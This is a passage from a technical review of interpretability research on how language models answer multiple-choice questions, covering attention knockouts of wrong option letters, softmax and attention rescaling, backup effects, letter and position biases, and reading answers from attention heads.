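Suharitdamrong and colleagues repeated the AV-Odyssey knockouts on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni. They claim that their findings hold for both sizes, but show the larger model's results only as curves. They also tested two sizes of another model, Video-SALMONN2 Plus, on AV-SpeakerBench and WorldSense, where every question is about a single video, but they list no AV-Odyssey test for it. The evidence that wrong letters compete in prompts with several items therefore comes from two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni.

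The researchers also report the same pattern in each task, but some of these samples are small. Only 46 of the 200 questions about instruments have the order used in the main analysis, and the model won't have answered all of those correctly. The researchers report no error bars because the model gives the same answers every time they run it, but the result could still change with a different set of questions.

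Suharitdamrong and colleagues think the two kinds of prompt differ because of the number of separate items. In their account, information from a single video follows one path and wrong letters have no direct effect, whereas information from several items follows two paths and wrong letters count against the right one. But Kim and colleagues also saw the right answer's probability rise when they blocked wrong options, and each of their questions was about a single video. Suharitdamrong and colleagues cite that work as agreeing with theirs, but it agrees only about the right option.

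The disagreement could have several causes:

- Most of the tasks in the earlier work have two options, so blocking the wrong one leaves no alternative. Blocking one wrong option of several might do less.
- The models differ, and so do the windows (nine layers and seven).
- The earlier work certainly blocked the option texts, and the later work may not have done so.
- If Qwen2.5-Omni was already very confident on the single-video questions that it got right, there was little room for a rise.

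The single-video and multi-item prompts differ in their options as well as in the number of items. In AV-SpeakerBench, an option describes something in the video, such as "the man with glasses". In AV-Odyssey, an option only points to an item, and each wrong option points to an image or sound that is in the prompt. This may give the wrong options more influence, however many items there are.

An experimenter could test this by keeping the task the same and changing one thing at a time. The four images could become four frames of one video, with the options still reading "first image" to "fourth image". If blocking the wrong options still raised the probability of the right letter, the number of separate items would not be the cause. In a second test, the options could describe the images ("the violin", "the drum") instead of numbering them.

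Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that information collects in late tokens because these can draw on everything before them. Prompt order offers another way to check this. In 161 of their 1,304 questions, the question comes first, then the reference, then the candidates. If the suggestion is right, the candidates should take over the role of the reference in these prompts. Their tokens could also encode how well each candidate matches the reference, which they can't do when the reference comes last. The published breakdowns separate results by task and by the two directions of matching, but not by prompt order.

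## Why blocking wrong letters can raise the right one

When Suharitdamrong and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the wrong letters, the probability of the right letter rose. They concluded that the wrong options compete with the right one, but the probability could also have risen for reasons that don't involve competition.

### Three explanations for the same rise

The simplest explanation is that the output probabilities add up to one. Suppose that A is right and that the logits for A, B, C and D are 3, 1, 1 and 1. Counting only the four letters, A has a probability of

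$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+3e^1} = 0.71$$

Heads at the last token may have been copying B, C and D to some extent. A block stops this copying and might lower the three wrong logits to 0:

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+3e^0} = 0.87$$

A's probability rises by 22 percent in relative terms, even though its logit is still 3. Under this explanation, the model computes support for each option separately, and lowering one letter's logit raises another's probability only because of the final softmax.

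Attention weights add up to one as well. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows that setting attention scores to minus infinity has the same effect as deleting the blocked weights and dividing the others by what remains:

$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1-a_W}$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight on an unblocked position $j$, and $a_W$ is the total weight on the wrong letters. If a head gives the right letter, A, a weight of 0.20 and the wrong letters a total of 0.30, blocking the wrong letters raises A's weight to 0.20/0.70, or 0.29. A head that copies letters then copies A more strongly. If full attention to A would add 5 to A's logit, the head's contribution grows from 1 to 1.43. With the other logits unchanged, A's probability rises from 0.71 to 0.79, an increase of 11 percent. This increase would occur even if the positions of the wrong letters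 had contributed nothing to the logits.

The word "compete" suggests the stronger claim that the wrong letters supply information that lowers the right letter's logit. A head that copies B might also lower A's logit, or a later MLP might lower it in response to evidence for B. Suppose A's logit is 3 with this information and 4 without it, while the wrong letters' logits stay at 1. Blocking the wrong letters then raises A's probability from 0.71 to 0.87, the same rise as in the first example, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the four probabilities alone.

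### Measurements that separate the explanations

The three explanations lead to different predictions about the right letter's logit. Each column of this table assumes that only one explanation applies, although a model could easily combine all three.

| Experiment | Softmax at the output | Rescaled attention | Opposing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| block the wrong letters | no change | rises | rises |
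| remove the wrong letters' values but keep all attention weights | no change | no change | rises |
| block other tokens with the same total weight | no change | rises about as much | rises less or not at all |

Adding the same number to every logit changes no probability, so a logit has to be measured against a reference point. McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary. If blocking changes the length of the last token's vector, the final normalisation rescales all the logits. When McGrath and colleagues calculate a single layer's direct contribution, they keep the normalisation factor from the undisturbed run.

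The experiment in the second row isolates the effect of rescaling. With $v_j$ for the value vector at position $j$, a head produces these outputs:

$$\text{blocking: } \frac{1}{1-a_W}\sum_{j\notin W} a_j v_j \qquad\qquad \text{removing values: } \sum_{j\notin W} a_j v_j$$

Within one head, blocking therefore has the same effect as removing the values and then multiplying the result by $1/(1-a_W)$, which is 1.43 in the example. If the right letter's logit rises under both blocking and removal, rescaling can't fully explain the rise. The test is worth repeating with average values from other questions in place of zeros.

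*Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares masking a token with removing its value, using the first token in the sequence of a model that controls a robot. Masking changed the robot's final action less than removing the value did, from all 15 starting states. Directly after the attention step, however, masking had caused the larger disturbance on average, so the other tokens' larger weights do not seem to have simply made up for the loss. Rescaling those weights evidently has a significant effect, and how it will change the output is hard to predict.

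For the third experiment, a researcher could block words of the question that together receive a weight of 0.30, which would also raise the right letter's weight to 0.29. If the right letter's logit then rises as much as it does after blocking the wrong letters, the wrong letters have no special role. The blocked weights have to match in each head, and the chosen words must be ones that don't otherwise matter to the last token's computation.

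Some correlational evidence makes rescaled attention plausible. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) examines heads in vision-language models that attend strongly to the option letters and copy them. Accuracy was higher with letter sets where these heads had a larger gap between their highest and second-highest attention weights. Blocking the wrong letters widens this gap artificially. But a clear choice earlier in the model could produce both the wide gap and the right answer.

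None of these experiments removes everything a wrong letter contributes, because its content can also reach the last token indirectly through other positions, as *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) points out. In the planet question, the letter B could still influence the last token through "Mercury", the letters C and D, or the word "Answer". A knockout measures only what the direct connection adds to these indirect routes.

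### What the relative change leaves out

A probability that starts at $p$ can rise by at most $1/p - 1$ in relative terms, which is 11 percent at $p = 0.9$ and 2 percent at $p = 0.98$. So a block that hardly raises the probability of a confident answer may still have a large effect on its logit.

The measure also makes rises look smaller than falls. At a probability of 0.9, adding 1 to the right letter's logit raises the probability by 7 percent, while subtracting 1 lowers it by 15 percent. If blocking the right letter lowered its logit by as much as blocking the wrong letters raised it, a plot of relative changes would make the right letter look about twice as important as the wrong ones.

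Averages can also mislead when one question accounts for most of the change. Suppose a block raises the right letter's probability from 0.95 to 0.96 on nine questions and from 0.30 to 0.60 on a tenth. The average relative rise is 11 percent, almost all of it from the tenth question. Researchers should therefore report the starting probabilities and the spread of the changes, or use differences between logits.

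The knockouts of wrong letters cover only questions that the model answered correctly, so blocking the alternatives might raise any letter the model chooses, right or wrong. An experimenter could test this by blocking A, C and D on planet questions that the model wrongly answers with B. If B's probability rises, a letter does not have to be right for blocking the others to raise it.

General damage to the model alone is unlikely to explain an average rise in the right letter's probability. The analysis includes only questions the model answered correctly, so the right letter starts ahead on all of them. Damage would tend to make the four letters more equal, which would lower the right letter's probability.

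Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, show how much can depend on including the failures. They gave Qwen2.5-VL 7B multiple-choice questions about one image and added five irrelevant ones. They then blocked attention in layers 9 to 17 and counted both the failures that this repaired and the correct answers that it spoiled:

| Blocked connection | Failures repaired | Correct answers spoiled |
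|---|---|---|
| from irrelevant images to text tokens | 47% | 5% |
| between images | 10% | 57% |

With correct answers alone, the first block would have looked like a slightly harmful intervention, and its benefit would have gone unnoticed.

Huynh and colleagues also checked whether the irrelevant images did harm just by making the prompt longer. Five of them lowered accuracy by 13.3 points on average across three models, while five black images of the same size lowered it by 3.2, so most of the harm came from what the images showed. Telling Qwen which image was relevant recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points it had lost. The answer options were the same with and without the irrelevant images, so this experiment did not test the effect of wrong options. A similar control for letters would replace the wrong options with neutral text of the same length and measure how much of their effect remains.

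### Erasing distractors in a memory test

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) separates attention from content more directly, using a task without answer options. In the N-back test, a person or model goes through a series of letters and says whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. With N = 2, the last letter of "k, t, r, t" is a match. The last letter of "t, k, r, t" is not, because the earlier t is three places back instead of two. A repeated letter at the wrong distance is called a lure.

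Gong tested 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. At N = 2, the median model wrongly reported a match for 79 percent of the lures just before or after the target position, compared with 4 percent of other non-matches. Softmax attention may be too diffuse to focus on the target and so includes its neighbours, or the heads may attend to the target while the content of other letters interferes with the decision. When the models missed a true match, their most important heads attended away from the target in only 7 to 16 percent of cases, which favours the interference explanation.

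To test this causally, Gong sharpened the attention of the top three heads by dividing their scores by a number below one before the softmax. In a separate test, Gong identified the 19 directions in the residual stream that distinguish the 20 possible letters, then removed half of this information from every earlier letter except the target. The outcome measure is sensitivity (d′), which is the distance between the model's responses to matches and to non-matches in units of their spread, and is 0 at chance.

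| Intervention | Median change in d′ |
|---|---|
| sharpen the top three heads | +0.05 |
| remove half of the distractors' letter identity | +0.60 |
| remove equally many random directions | −0.03 |
| remove the target's letter identity | −1.54 |

Removing the distractors' identity helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. In a subset of these tests, false alarms fell from 23 to 9 percent while the rate of correctly reported matches barely changed. The benefit was largest in Qwen2.5-14B at N = 3, where d′ rose from 1.60 to 3.38. Sharpening or flattening attention in every head at once didn't support the attention explanation either, because flattening worked best in 19 of 30 cases and sharpening in only 2.

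Gong explains the result with a simple model of the decision:

$$d'(\alpha) = \frac{s + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}$$

Here $s$ is the signal from the target, $\beta$ is the systematic shift that the distractors cause, $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance they add, $\sigma_z^2$ is the variance of all other noise, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distractors' content that the experimenter removes. If $s = 2$, $\beta = -0.5$ and both variances are 1, d′ is 1.06. Removing half of the content raises it to 1.57. The formula predicts that complete removal helps most, but in the data it helped less than half removal (+0.46).

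The formula is still useful for thinking about wrong letters because it separates two ways distractors can harm the decision. They can push it systematically in the wrong direction, as $\beta$ does, or make it noisier. Only the systematic push resembles options that work against the right one.

The experiment doesn't fully separate content from attention. Gong changed the residual stream, from which the model computes both keys and values, so the erasure could also have changed where the heads attend. When models chose a lure, the top heads attended more to a neighbouring line than to the target in 91 to 96 percent of cases. Erasing the lure's letter may have helped partly by making its key a worse match for the query. Removing letter identity from the values alone would separate the two effects.

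The task also differs from a multiple-choice question. The model answers "m" for a match or "-" for none, so copying a distractor can't directly raise the logit of a rival answer. The target is a place in a sequence, and the lures are designed to resemble it. Gong's results show that unwanted content can harm a decision even when the heads find the right item, but not that option letters interfere with one another in this way.

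### Do the options exchange information?

Options could also affect each other before the model compares them at the end. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, tested this in Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that scores options instead of writing an answer. Each option starts with a marker token, followed by a name and a description, such as "billing" and a sentence about which messages belong there. Laya computes one score at each marker, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Its attention runs in both directions, so a marker can take in the text after it. In an ordinary language model, the causal mask prevents an option letter from doing this.

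The researchers moved every name to another option's description, so that one option had the right name and another the right description. A version of Laya that they had fine-tuned followed the misplaced name on 67 percent of 320 questions. They then blocked various connections, some in layers 14 to 17 and others in all 28 layers:

| Blocked connection | Layers | Follows the misplaced name | Accuracy with names in place |
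|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 67% | 90% |
| marker to its own name | 14–17 | 16% | 90% |
| marker to its own description | 14–17 | 86% | 88% |
| marker to the other options | 14–17 | 67% | 90% |
| marker to the question | 14–17 | 67% | 91% |
| names and descriptions to other options | all | 76% | 87% |

The choice depended on what each marker received from its own option and hardly at all on the other options. Blocking connections between options in any four-layer window changed the rate by less than 6 points, so Khan and colleagues describe the effect as flat. The last row is a partial exception, since blocking these connections in all layers raised the rate by 9 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly 4. Names and descriptions apparently get some useful information from the other options, a little at a time over many layers.

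Laya is close to a pure example of the output explanation. Its options exchange little information, but when one option's score falls, the softmax raises the probabilities of all the others.

The experiment also includes a rough version of the control with other tokens. In the middle layers, the markers gave about 27 percent of their attention to the question. Their attention to their own name was only 12 percent even in the layers where it was highest. Blocking the question should therefore have rescaled the remaining weights more than blocking the name, but it changed the rate by at most 3 points in any window. This suggests that rescaling doesn't explain the large effect of blocking the names. The result is weaker evidence about confidence, because rescaling strengthens the name and the description alike and needn't change which option wins.

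Swapping the names separates the right option from the one the model chooses. When the names were not swapped, blocking either the name or the description barely affected accuracy, because each was enough to identify the right option. An experiment with only those questions would have suggested that neither mattered. Another version of Laya, trained on questions with reassigned names, followed a misplaced name only 11 percent of the time, but 56 percent once the researchers blocked the descriptions. The name still had a strong influence, but the description normally outweighed it.

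Experimenters could build a similar conflict into lettered questions, with one hint that favours A and another that favours B. The results for Laya may not hold for lettered questions, because its questions are synthetic and it never has to collect all the options at the last token to output a letter.

### Backup behaviour after an ablation

The measured effect of a block also depends on how later components respond. Later attention layers can compensate for the block, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Their Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain the compensation.

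Late MLPs, by contrast, lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and lowered it less when an ablation reduced the support for that token. Both responses partly offset the ablation, so blocking the right letter may seem to do less harm than the loss of information would cause on its own. If blocking the wrong letters increases the right letter's lead, the late MLPs may lower its logit more, which would hide part of the rise.

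Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this apparent repair is already present before the ablation. They studied four models that judged statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They then varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in these core neurons, from 1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict:

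$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -2$, the component contributes −1.5 in the intact model and +0.5 when the signal is gone. An ablation study would measure this change as a repair of 2, although the component followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight. Of the 81 components they tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 strengthened the core signal. They picked components connected with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not be typical. Straight lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted fairly well the contributions at strengths in between.

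Counterweights make competition between options harder to identify, because they lower the right answer's logit in the intact model without representing any wrong option. If blocking the wrong letters happened to weaken a counterweight's input, the right letter's logit would rise, even if the experimenter removed only the values. A researcher who wants to attribute the rise to a particular wrong option should therefore vary that option. If the option is responsible, a tempting wrong answer such as "Mercury" should lower the right letter's logit more than an absurd one such as "teapot".

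Backups are easy to miss when an experimenter removes one component at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks at eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 heads. The paper ranks the heads first by the effect of ablating each one alone, and then by how much their importance grows once the three main heads are gone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 60 percent of the time by the first method and 94 percent by the second. Backups could also explain why wrong letters had no clear effect in questions about a single video. Blocking the wrong letters together with the option texts and the tokens that follow them would test for a backup route.

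## Preferences for a letter regardless of its content

A model may answer "B" because it favours the letter B or whichever option comes second. On a hard question, this preference can outweigh the option texts. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured such preferences in 20 models. On 1,000 MMLU questions, with each letter correct 250 times, LLaMA 30B answered A 34.6 percent of the time and D 15.8 percent. Moving every right answer in MMLU to A raised its accuracy from 53.1 to 68.2 percent, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2 percent.

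### Symbol or position

In an ordinary prompt, a preference for B and a preference for second place lead to the same answers, even if the experimenter moves the option texts. To separate the two, the experimenter has to move the letters, as in the shuffled planet question with the order C, A, D, B. Suppose an undecided model answers B to the ordinary prompt. After the shuffle, a preference for the symbol B leads to Jupiter on the fourth line, while a preference for second place leads to Mercury, whose letter is now A.

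Many evaluations reorder the answer texts but leave the letters in place, so they can't separate the effect of a letter from the effect of its position. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that some models avoid D, and acknowledges this limitation. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a question-answering system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions. Its developers asked each question again with the texts in other orders and took a majority vote. This can correct the answers, but it doesn't show why the system chose D so often.

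Zheng and colleagues did shuffle the letters. For each letter they calculated the share of questions the model got right when that letter was the answer, and used the standard deviation of these shares as their measure of bias. These are the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU:

| Prompt | Bias (points) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary letters | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9% |
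| no letters | 1.0 | 66.7% |

If the model had preferred a position in the list, the shuffle would have spread that preference over all four letters and reduced the bias. The bias hardly changed, so Zheng and colleagues attribute most of it to the letters themselves. Position had a smaller effect that varied irregularly with the model and the task.

The test without letters is harder to interpret because the model has to answer with the words of an option, which changes the form of the answer as well as the prompt. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) adds an intermediate condition, in which the letters stay in the prompt but the researchers score the words. They tested the image model LLaVA-1.5-7B on 191 questions. Without letters, its answers still depended on the order of the options, which a preference for a letter can't explain.

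In newer models, position may matter more than the symbol. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tests whether models can answer legal questions from the options alone. Anthropic's Sonnet favoured the last position under different sets of labels. The labels affected only the strength of this preference, which was about 50% greater with one set than with another. Both this result and the shuffle are causal, since the experimenters changed the labels themselves. The two papers may disagree because they tested different models, or because a model that can't see the question has little to use except its preferences.

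The legal study also checks whether a model uses the content of the options at all. If it doesn't, its accuracies with the right answer in first, second, third and fourth place add up to exactly 1, however strongly it prefers one letter. One model's accuracies added up to 1.427, so it was using the option texts as well. Amazon's Nova Pro reached 1.085, too close to 1 to distinguish from chance.

### A prior for each letter

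Zheng and colleagues describe the preference as a prior, a probability that the model gives to a letter regardless of the option text behind it:

$$P_{\text{observed}}(d_i) = \frac{1}{Z}\;P_{\text{prior}}(d_i)\;P_{\text{content}}(o_i)$$

Here $d_i$ is a letter, $o_i$ is the option text it labels, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The prior covers preferences for a place as well as for a symbol, because each letter keeps its place in the list. With invented numbers for the planet question, it can reverse the answer:

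| Option | Prior | Content | Product | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Venus | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 31% |
| B. Mercury | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 50% |
| C. Mars | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 10% |
| D. Jupiter | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 8% |

The content favours Venus, but the model answers B. If Venus and Mercury swap letters, Venus gets the larger prior and becomes the model's answer, with 69 percent probability.

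In logits, the prior adds a fixed amount to each letter's score. Here it favors B over A by ln(0.40/0.15), or 0.98, while the content favors Venus (A) over Mercury (B) by only ln(0.50/0.30), or 0.51. The model would have answered correctly if the content lead had been above 0.98. A letter preference therefore does the most harm on questions where the content lead is small, and even a strong preference can have little effect on accuracy when a test is easy for the model.

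Mercury does not weaken Venus in this example. But if part of B's initial advantage depended on attention to the letter B in the prompt, blocking that attention would raise A's probability, much as in the knockouts that researchers have interpreted as competition.

Rotating the option texts removes the prior. Over four rotations each text stands once under each letter, and the logarithms of its probabilities add up to

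$$\sum_{r=1}^{4}\log P_r(o) = 4\log P_{\text{content}}(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{4}\log P_{\text{prior}}(d_i) - \sum_{r=1}^{4}\log Z_r$$

The last two terms are the same for every option, so the option with the highest sum is the one with the best content. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scores small models this way because they strongly prefer certain positions. Averaging the logarithms for each letter instead of each text gives the prior. Zheng and colleagues estimate this prior from a small share of the questions, such as 5 percent, and divide it out of the rest, so each remaining question needs only one run.

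The cancellation is exact only if the prior stays the same in every rotation and the order of the options doesn't affect how the model judges their content. The causal mask makes the second assumption doubtful, because the model can compare Mercury and Venus at the position of whichever comes second, but not at the position of the first. The formula also describes only the output, so even a perfect fit wouldn't show that one part of the model computes the prior and another judges the content.

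### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested more recent models on about 14,000 MMLU questions. They put the right answer at A in every question, then at B, C and D. The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst accuracy:

| Model | Letter only | Letter only, after five solved examples | After written reasoning |
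|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less of this bias. The smallest model is clearly the worst, but among the others, the gap for direct answers doesn't consistently shrink as models get larger. Qwen3 235B has a larger gap than Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek V4 has a larger gap than V3.2, which is a smaller model. Solved examples in the prompt can also introduce a preference. With five, Qwen3 1.7B lost 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. English may be the easiest case, since GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese even with written reasoning.

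The letters stayed in alphabetical order, so these figures combine the effects of letter and position. Models also differ in which option they prefer. In *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and LLaMA models chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the last. A cause shared by all models, such as the frequency of "A" in English text, can't alone explain both preferences.

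### Pruning the output matrix

Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, tried to find the parameters behind the preference and remove them. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, which leans towards D, Bloomz 7B, which leans towards A, and Mistral 7B Instruct. Their pruning method works as follows:

1. Run the model on one question with the options in every possible order. Average the internal states from the runs with a wrong answer and subtract the average from the runs with a right answer. Average this difference over 32 questions to get a vector $b$.
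2. Score each entry $i$ of this vector by its effect through the unembedding $W$, which turns the final state into logits: $s_i = \sum_j b_i W_{ij}$, where $j$ runs over the whole vocabulary.
3. Set the rows of $W$ with the highest scores to zero, 32 rows in Llama and Mistral and 128 in Bloomz.

The question is the same in every order, so subtracting removes most of the question's content. The researchers use only questions that the model gets right in half to two thirds of the orders. If the model favours D, its wrong answers will mostly be D and its right answers will be more varied, so $b$ should point partly towards D. It will also contain any other differences between wrong and right answers, such as lower confidence in the wrong ones.

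The second step seems poorly suited to its purpose. An entry that raises D's logit and lowers A's by the same amount creates a preference for D over A but adds nothing to the sum. An entry that raises every token's logit equally gets a high score, even though the softmax cancels its effect.

Choi and colleagues also tried adding "I don't know" to the options and then taking the most probable of the original letters. The new option can't be chosen, and the probability it takes from the other options doesn't change their ranking, so the answer can change only if the extra line shifts the original letters' logits relative to each other.

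To measure bias, they compare how often each letter is right, $p_i$, with how often the model chooses it, $q_i$:

$$\text{bias} = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

This is zero when the two distributions match. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult grade-school science questions, they report these accuracies, with the bias in brackets:

| Model | Unchanged | Rows pruned | "I don't know" added | Both |
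|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3% (0.494) | 56.7% (0.302) | 60.7% (0.231) | 65.3% (0.124) |
| Bloomz 7B | 43.9% (0.283) | 46.8% (0.191) | 48.9% (0.147) | 48.8% (0.088) |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% (0.040) | 67.2% (0.040) | 69.8% (0.019) | 69.5% (0.019) |

These results are causal, because the researchers changed the parameters and the prompt. In Llama and Bloomz, the pruned rows contributed to the bias. In Mistral they apparently didn't. Even on MMLU-Redux, where Mistral's bias was larger (0.186), pruning didn't change it. Pruning random rows would show how much the effect depends on which rows are pruned. Pruning 32 rows also lowered Llama's score for summarising news articles from 20.4 to 16.6 on ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference.

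The added option helped more than pruning did. The researchers expected it to help by letting the model express uncertainty, but its meaning may matter less than they thought. When the option read "I know the answer" instead, Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Redux still rose from 41.8 to 45.6 percent, compared with 47 to 48 percent for "I don't know". Mistral's fell from 46.4 to 9.7 percent, which is far below chance and hard to explain if the scoring really excluded the added option. Putting the added option at the end also means the fourth option is no longer last, which would help a model that favors the last option. But Llama still scored 46.1 percent with "I don't know" at the top, which leaves an original option last, so this can't explain most of the gain.

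Much of Llama's bias may come from the way the researchers read its answer. For each letter, they added the logits of the versions with and without a space in front. This amounts to multiplying the two probabilities, so a form the model would hardly ever output counts as much as the usual one. In a separate test, they let the unmodified Llama write out its answer and matched the text to the most similar option. Llama scored 65.7 percent with a bias of only 0.007, making it about as accurate as the pruned model with the added option and much less biased. Bloomz and Mistral were less accurate when tested this way, so the explanation is specific to Llama.

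### Changing the symbols

Labels can affect accuracy even when a model doesn't prefer one letter to another. Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, gave five models the same questions with four sets of labels. These are some of the accuracies on RACE-Middle, a reading test for middle-school pupils:

| Model | A–D | i–iv | 1–4 | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.9% | 26.0% | 39.1% | 49.5% |
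| Llama 2 70B | 83.8% | 80.1% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 65.7% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.4% | 54.5% | 79.3% | 79.0% |

The paper reports an average gap of about 10 points between the best and worst labels, but this comes largely from the Roman numerals. Without them, the gap in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral stays below 2.5 points on all three tests. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may read "i" as the pronoun.

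Yang and colleagues then patched attention heads in Llama 2 7B between prompts that differed only in their labels. The most influential heads were in the middle layers and attended mainly to the option symbols. They attribute the bias to these heads, but this experiment would pick out any head that copies the symbol into the answer, whether or not that head causes errors. Chinchilla's correct letter heads also copy the symbol into the answer.

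Setting the outputs of the top 32 heads to zero raised accuracy with Roman numerals from 26.0 to 35.8 percent but lowered it with the letters A to D from 46.9 to 43.7 percent, so these heads hurt accuracy with the numerals and help with the letters. Pushing each head's output further from its average over many questions worked better. This strengthens whatever is specific to the current question, and it raised accuracy to 39.3 percent with Roman numerals and 49.0 percent with letters. These effects are causal, but the evidence comes from a single model.

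Image models answer more accurately with labels that give the letter-copying heads a wider margin between their two highest attention weights. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* reports correlations of 0.930 across four sets of labels on one benchmark and 0.934 across five sets on another. With only four points, unrelated quantities would correlate that strongly about 7 percent of the time. The researchers changed the labels but did not directly change the attention, so the results show that labels affect accuracy, but only that the margin is correlated with it.

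The same study found that tokenization had a much larger effect. Some tokenizers merge an opening bracket and a letter into one token, "(A", so the token "A" never appears in the prompt. Accuracy was lower in formats where this happened, by an average of 43 percent in LLaVA-1.5 and 18 percent in Qwen2-VL, but slightly higher in Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-4. Perhaps the heads that copy a letter in the affected models can't detect it inside the merged token. The formats also differ in their brackets, so this explanation needs a separate test.

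### The space before the letter

After "Answer:", an evaluator can look up the probability of the token " A", which includes the space, or put the space in the prompt and look up "A", which produces the same text. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods on MMLU in 15 models. All of them were more accurate when the letter's token included the space, 13 of them significantly so. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.5 to 63.9 percent. Qwen 2.5 72B rose from 81.9 to 83.2 percent and overtook Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had ranked first with the bare letter. On HellaSwag, Qwen gained more than 11 points.

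The choice also affects how reliable a model's probabilities are. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 7.4 to 1.7 points. The researchers changed only the tokenization, so it caused the difference, but they don't establish how. The reason may be that a lone space, like the one at the end of a prompt, is rare in training text, because tokenizers usually attach a space to the next word.

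The letters in the option list follow a line break, so they appear as tokens without a leading space ("A" rather than " A"). If heads copied the exact token, looking up "A" should work best, but it did worse than looking up " A". Putting a space before each letter in the list should then have increased the advantage of " A", but in Llama 3.1 8B the advantage shrank from 2.5 to 1.4 points. These results fit better with heads that copy the letter's identity, while other parts of the model produce the form that comes next in the text.

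## When the emitted letter differs from what the model has computed

A model with a strong preference for the letter B can answer B even when the option texts favour the right answer, Venus, so a wrong letter doesn't prove that the model lacks the right answer. The model may lack the knowledge, but it may also select the right option and fail to link it to its letter, or something in the prompt may push it towards a different output, such as a refusal. To separate these causes, researchers have compared the emitted letter with signals inside the model and with longer written answers.

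### Reading the choice from one attention head

Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, ignore the model's output and read the answer from a single attention head. For each option $i$ they compute a query-key score, or QK-score:

$$S^{(l,h)}_i = q_N^{(l,h)\top}\, k_{t_i}^{(l,h)}$$

Here $q_N$ is the query of head $h$ in layer $l$ at the last token, and $k_{t_i}$ is the same head's key at a token that represents the option, usually the line break after its text. The option with the highest score counts as the head's answer. In the planet question, a head's answer is A if its query at the final colon matches the key at the line break after "Venus" better than the keys for the other options.

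The QK-score differs slightly from the score the head uses. Llama models rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that attention can take distance into account. The QK-score leaves out this rotation, so the option with the highest QK-score does not always get the most attention.

To choose the head, the researchers tried every head on 500 labeled questions, 5 percent of a dataset, and kept the most accurate one. They then tested it on the other 95 percent. They added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question, although neither is ever right. This exposes heads that always pick the last option, because their accuracy would drop from 25 percent with four options to close to zero with six.

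The table compares the accuracy of the emitted letter with that of the chosen head when the prompt contains no solved examples. CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue asks for the most suitable reply in a conversation.

| Model | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.7% → 33.6% | 31.1% → 41.4% | 26.5% → 33.0% | 21.1% → 37.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3% → 61.0% | 54.9% → 70.6% | 33.5% → 60.9% | 46.6% → 52.3% |
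| Llama 3 70B | 75.3% → 74.5% | 82.0% → 87.6% | 82.5% → 82.1% | 44.3% → 67.8% |

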